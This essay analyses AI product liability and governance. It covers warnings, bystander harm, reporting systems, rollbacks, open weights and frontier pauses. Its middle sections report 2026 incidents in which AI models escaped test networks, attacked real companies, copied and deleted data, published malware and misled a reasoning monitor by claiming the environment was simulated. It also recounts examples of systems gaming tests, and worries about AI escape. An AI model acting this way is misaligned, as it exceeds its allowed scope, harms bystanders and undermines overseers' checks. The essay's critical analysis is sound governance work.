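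The law can also encourage the wrong controls. A supplier that fears claims for failure to warn can add another warning for almost nothing, while redesign costs money and may look like an admission. In the Goodrich case, the Texas court allowed the jury to hear about the company's later switch to a stronger bead. Testing carries a similar risk, because a supplier that measures a failure can no longer claim ignorance of it. In 1976, 15 years before it began to use the stronger bead, Goodrich ran an internal test whose stated purpose was to produce evidence for lawsuits. Courts can counter the incentive to avoid testing by treating a failure to test as carelessness in itself.

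Damages also come too late for the person who died, and a bankrupt supplier may not pay them in full. Some plaintiffs are therefore seeking court orders as well as money. The complaint against the five developers asks for an injunction, which could require them to change their practices before anyone else is hurt. Eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection law on 14 October 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had brought a similar case in June. Courts hearing such cases compare the notice under the text box with everything else the company tells the public, so a supplier that advertises a product as trustworthy may get little credit for adding in small type that it makes mistakes.

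## Harm that users cannot prevent, and withdrawal

A supplier who blames an injury on an ignored warning assumes that somebody could have heeded it. Stated use limits likewise depend on an informed user who has time to act before a fault causes harm. A patient reading a chatbot's advice about her medicine can do so, at least in principle. But an AI agent may act faster than its user can check, the victim may be a bystander who never saw the warning, or the harm may occur before the product has any users. A series of accidents in 2026 had all three features.

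### Break-ins during security tests

AI companies test how well their models can hack, partly to decide which safeguards to add before release. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The exercise should take place on a closed network. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from such a network through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

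Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three real organisations. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. In each case the instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

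| Model | What it did | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the fictional target's name, copied user data and deleted records | Noted in its reasoning that the company was real, and carried on |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Wrote that it was in a simulation, and carried on |
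| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Irregular, an outside testing company, had built all four exercises. In August Meta said that an Irregular misconfiguration had given one of Meta's models internet access too, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service (*Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, Claims Journal, 2026). The next month Google confirmed that Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May, again during an Irregular test. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the models took no information. Three competitors with separate models and safety teams had all relied on the same contractor's set-up, so their controls were much less independent than they looked.

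### Agents that outpace their users

Each of the Claude runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work without human involvement. Mythos 5's malicious software was online for about an hour before PyPI, the public library where it had been published, removed it automatically. In that hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. A supervisor who checked every hour could easily have been too late to prevent this.

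The time needed to check each action limits how much a person can supervise. If each of n agents takes an action every t seconds, and a person needs c seconds to check one, the person can check at most a fraction t/(n × c) of the actions. With one agent acting every 10 seconds and 30 seconds per check, that is a third. With 20 agents it is one in 60. Unless something indicated which actions to check, even a reviewer who never made a mistake would then stop fewer than 2 per cent of the dangerous ones.

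The supplier can make the agent ask for approval before it acts, but users approve nearly all such requests, and the waiting uses up the time the agent was supposed to save. It makes more sense to sort actions by whether anyone can undo them. An agent can edit a file without waiting if an earlier version is saved, because a person can review the result afterwards. It should need permission to publish software, pay money or delete the only copy of something, or be unable to do these things at all.

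Another option is a reviewer that works as fast as the agent. Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three, and the classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions would have blocked two. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had written that the environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true, as a human reviewer might have.

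### Bystanders

One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that routinely installs new software from PyPI to scan it for malicious code. Mythos 5 had not chosen this company as a target. The company had no contract with Anthropic and had never seen its terms of use, and a notice about Claude's mistakes would not have helped it. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organisations in the July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

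Bystanders can take general precautions. Better security might have kept the models out of several systems that they entered through weak passwords or access points with no password. But the argument that a warning respects people's choices doesn't apply to bystanders, who never chose to use the product. A patient who consults a chatbot gets some benefit in return for the risk, but the security company got none.

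The user also has less reason to be careful when a stranger bears the loss. Suppose a business saves $1,000 a week by letting its agents run unsupervised, and this creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each week of doing $50 million of damage to other people. The expected damage is $5,000 a week, so the arrangement does more harm than good, but the business still profits unless the victims can make it pay. Warning the business doesn't change this incentive. The business may even learn from an accurate warning that the danger is mostly to others.

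### Harm before release

During a test there may be no user. Anthropic had also switched off the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public products, because a test with the filters on would partly measure the filters. That left the models' own training and the closed network as the main controls, but nobody had checked that the network was closed.

About one in 23,500 runs in the July search (6 of 141,006) ended in a break-in. The rate among runs with an open connection may be much higher, because the total includes an unknown number of runs whose connection was properly closed. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found no further cases as serious as the four.

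Closing the connection would have prevented these four incidents, but some tests need the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

### A restriction that was not there

A closed network is a restricted configuration that can work without recognising dangerous requests, but only if somebody has actually closed it. Suppose a supplier uses 100 test environments and seals 99 of them. On average, 99 per cent of runs are safe, but every run in the last environment is exposed, including repeats of the same test. In all four of the Opus 4.7 runs, the model attacked the same company.

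This kind of error is easy to check for. Before each test, a program inside the environment can try to contact an outside address, and the test starts only if the attempt fails. Anthropic lists checking every connection and live monitoring among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. It also thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had specified which systems were part of the exercise. Instead, the models were falsely told that there was no internet connection, so they could explain every real system they found as part of the exercise.

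In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. Six weeks later it had changed its view and attributed the models' behaviour partly to biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task. When its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

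In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the later models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. They did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the rates may not apply to real systems. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

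### Korzekwa's argument

The incidents bear on an argument that Korzekwa (2023) made three years earlier in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*. He wrote that many proposals for regulating AI assume a company builds a system, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. This approach suits a car with a faulty brake line, which poses little danger to the public until it is on a public road. Korzekwa thought it would fail for advanced AI because nobody can reliably judge a finished system by testing it, and because the system may do serious harm before anyone releases it.

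He gave small examples of misleading tests. A simulated robot, trained on human feedback to grasp an object, learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera so that the robot appeared to be grasping it. In an evolution experiment, a researcher measured each digital organism in a separate test environment and tried to remove those that reproduced too fast. The surviving organisms stopped reproducing in the test environment and started again afterwards.

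Korzekwa argued that AI systems could cause harm even before release, because capable systems are likely to seek influence outside the setting their developers intended and are hard to confine. A system might exploit a flaw in its hardware or manipulate the staff. He thought that if it got out, the damage could be immense, and people outside the company would bear nearly all of it.

The problem with tests clearly affects today's products. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal misalignment this severe, and the company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs both that it was simulated and that it was real. Harm has also already occurred during development. The evidence that models are hard to confine comes mainly from OpenAI's case, because its models found their own way out, whereas the Claude models used a connection that was already open.

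These cases provide less support for Korzekwa's worry about influence. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. This is Anthropic's own finding, and METR, an outside evaluator, has agreed to investigate. The damage was also far from catastrophic. But Korzekwa was writing about more capable systems, so the limited damage in 2026 doesn't show he was wrong about them.

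He may have been too hard on product safety in general. He acknowledged that he was no expert on the rules, and some of them apply well before a product is sold. For instance, an American company must submit its plans to the FDA before it tests a new drug on people, and the FDA can stop the trial. A similar rule for AI could require a supplier to show that a test network is closed before running a capable model on it with the safeguards off.

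Korzekwa also conceded that rules like those for products may be useful alongside other rules, especially while regulators are still learning. Such rules work quite well for a chatbot that gives bad advice about epilepsy medicine, because that harm occurs after release and through a user. They are poorly suited to an agent that is still being tested if the only official check comes between building the model and selling it.

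### Finding a fault after release

Where users cannot prevent the harm and a restriction is unreliable, the supplier can withhold the product, go back to an earlier version, or recall it. After a release, how many people come to harm depends on how soon the supplier detects the fault, decides what to do and corrects it:

people harmed = reports needed ÷ share of cases reported + failures per week × weeks to decide and correct

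The imaginary chatbot still fails severely seven times a week with all three controls in place. Suppose all seven failures have one cause, 5 per cent of cases reach the supplier in a recognisable form, and the supplier acts after three reports. On average, 60 people are harmed by the time the third report arrives, which takes nearly nine weeks. If the supplier then needs two weeks to decide and correct the fault, another 14 people are harmed. If half of all cases reached the supplier in a recognisable form, an average of 6 people would be harmed by the time of the third report, instead of 60.

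The first part of the formula, the number of people harmed before the fault is found, does not depend on how common the fault is, because a rarer fault takes longer to find. For rare severe failures, better reporting may therefore save more people than a faster repair.

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a government reporting system for AI, modelled on those for medicines and transport. Its designers would have to decide which events count, what a report contains, who must file it and when, who sees it, and what penalties and protections apply. Gailmard and colleagues recommend compulsory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for lesser ones. If companies had to report every wrong answer, the serious cases could be missed among millions of trivial ones.

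Google's case supports making reporting compulsory. The break-ins happened in May, but Google confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal reported them in September, and TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says the company kept quiet for months. A prompt report might have led Irregular's other customers to check their connections. But a reporting rule can't help until someone notices the incident. Anthropic disclosed its first three cases within a week of finding them, but the earliest dated from April.

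The number of harm reports also needs to be compared with how much the product is used. Even then, a supplier that makes reporting easy may look worse than one that makes its reporting form hard to find.

### Deciding on a correction

A supplier can take a long time to act even after it learns of a fault. Lawn darts stayed on sale for 18 years after the FDA first proposed a ban. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) recommends that AI developers prepare much of the decision in advance, including which events trigger a response, who can authorize it, and what customers should use in the meantime. It divides the process into preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up, an approach borrowed from cybersecurity, and lists five kinds of correction.

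| Correction | Example | When it may be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block certain accounts | A few people cause most of the harm |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of answers per hour | The harm grows with volume or speed |
| Restrict functions | Filter answers or shorten the model's working memory | The supplier can identify the dangerous function or request |
| Restrict uses | Forbid high-stakes applications | The failures cluster in uses that somebody can police |
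| Shut the model down | Remove it from the market | Nobody can tell which uses are dangerous |

The first four are restricted configurations and limits on use, applied after a failure. They have the same weaknesses as before, though the supplier can now design them around at least one real case. Only a shutdown works without knowing where the next failure will come from, and only if the supplier controls every copy.

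O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented company that raises the number of requests customers may make each hour. The higher limit makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and attackers use them to destabilise a small country's government and steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved beforehand, such as emergency services, and then spends months tracking down the attackers. The exception matters because a sudden shutdown can also harm people who depend on the product.

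A supplier has reasons to hesitate before withdrawing a product. Withdrawal costs money, damages the supplier's reputation and may encourage lawsuits, while a competitor that stays on the market picks up the customers. These losses are immediate and easy to count, but nobody can identify the people a withdrawal would save, even after it succeeds.

### OpenAI's reversal of a flattering update

The best-known rollback of a chatbot was in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI published an account of the episode on 2 May.

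| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before release | Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but automated tests and trials with users looked good |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI released the update |
| 27 April | OpenAI concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions late that night |
| 28 April | OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

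OpenAI responded quickly once the fault reached the public. Its main mistake came earlier, when it gave more weight to users' approval than to testers' doubts. Approval is poor evidence of whether a model flatters its users, because people tend to like being flattered. OpenAI also had no test for flattery when it decided whether to release the model. It said afterwards that it would treat such problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the measurements looked good.

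Detection took only two days because the fault was widespread and users were posting examples of it online. A fault that occurred in one conversation in 10 million would have been harder to detect. At a billion conversations a week, it would cause about 29 failures in two days. If one in 20 of those were reported to the company, staff would receive only one or two reports, which they could easily take for isolated complaints.

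The correction was also easy because OpenAI still had the earlier version and knew that users found it tolerable. However, a rollback brings back any faults that the new version had fixed and leaves any that both versions share. If the chatbot had always given bad advice about epilepsy drugs, OpenAI would have had no safe version to restore.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone because it controls the computers that run ChatGPT. A supplier can switch off a model hosted this way within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable after the US Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 (Fudan University, *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework*, 2026).

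Some suppliers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which are enough to run it. OpenAI did this with Whisper. Anyone can copy the weights or alter them to remove the safeguards, and the supplier cannot change or withdraw the copies. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their proposals because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

A downloaded AI model is even harder to withdraw than lawn darts were, because a family could throw its set away and nobody could copy it for free. Tesla can send software updates to its recalled cars, but a downloaded model receives its supplier's updates only if the new owner wants them.

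Published weights cannot be recalled, so the decision to release them has to be right the first time. It is odd, then, that the Trump administration told developers in August 2026 that models with published weights would be exempt from its planned voluntary safety tests, as Claims Journal reported. Publication lets outside researchers examine a model and gives users a version that the supplier cannot change or withdraw. But it also means that a dangerous model stays available. Stolen weights cannot be recalled either, so a supplier can promise to recall a model only as long as it keeps the weights secure.

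### Anthropic's pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei also said that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which he wrote were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

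The pause on releases is consistent with the order of controls, and sensible: if a product is too dangerous to sell without a guard and the guard isn't good enough, the supplier should wait. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, which was meant to prevent harm before release. Neither measure withdrew anything that customers already had.

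The pause is to end when the misuse classifiers are good enough, but better classifiers will do little about ordinary wrong answers. Amodei's explanation gives no detection rate or number of trials, so outsiders will find it hard to judge when the classifiers have reached that point.

### The supplier as its own judge

Relying on Anthropic to make this decision has some advantages, because it knows more about its models than anyone else and can act in a day, without a hearing or a new law. The pause on releases postponed some launches, which presumably cost it money. Investors did not seem to mind the announcement, since the shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Caution may cost suppliers less than they fear, or investors may only have considered six weeks a short time.

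Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but expects the company to revise its commitments when they become inconvenient. He was writing in September, before the pause, about an earlier essay in which Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Amodei modeled this on bank supervisors, but Karpf points out that they have power because the government requires them to be there. Evaluators without that backing may be badly outmatched, or may hope to get a job at the company they are checking.

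Anthropic's agreement with METR illustrates Karpf's point. METR gets wide access to records and staff for eight weeks, but an extension requires Anthropic's consent, whereas a bank could not end its supervisors' visit by declining to renew it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs, and it may well do so.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic dropped one such promise, a commitment to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe. The argument for the change was that a company that stops while its competitors continue loses its influence and its chance to study the newest models. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* accepts that argument on its own terms but takes the change as an admission that voluntary commitments don't work. The November pause complicates this conclusion because Anthropic did stop without a binding promise, though it can also start again whenever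 it likes.

A sincere supplier can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic had every record of the break-ins and still misjudged how far its models were to blame. It deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but the same people might have been deciding on a release during the six weeks before it did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but doubts that careful management will be enough for much more capable ones.

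*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training or release when safety falls behind, and he suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. His company, Anthropic, is trying a 14-day wait on its own. The difference gives some idea of how much a supplier will do while its competitors are free to do less.

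A government that took over such decisions would need staff who understand the evidence. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon had put $4 billion into Anthropic alone. An agency with so little money would probably have to rely on the supplier's own tests, but it could require the supplier to publish how many trials it ran and how many failed.
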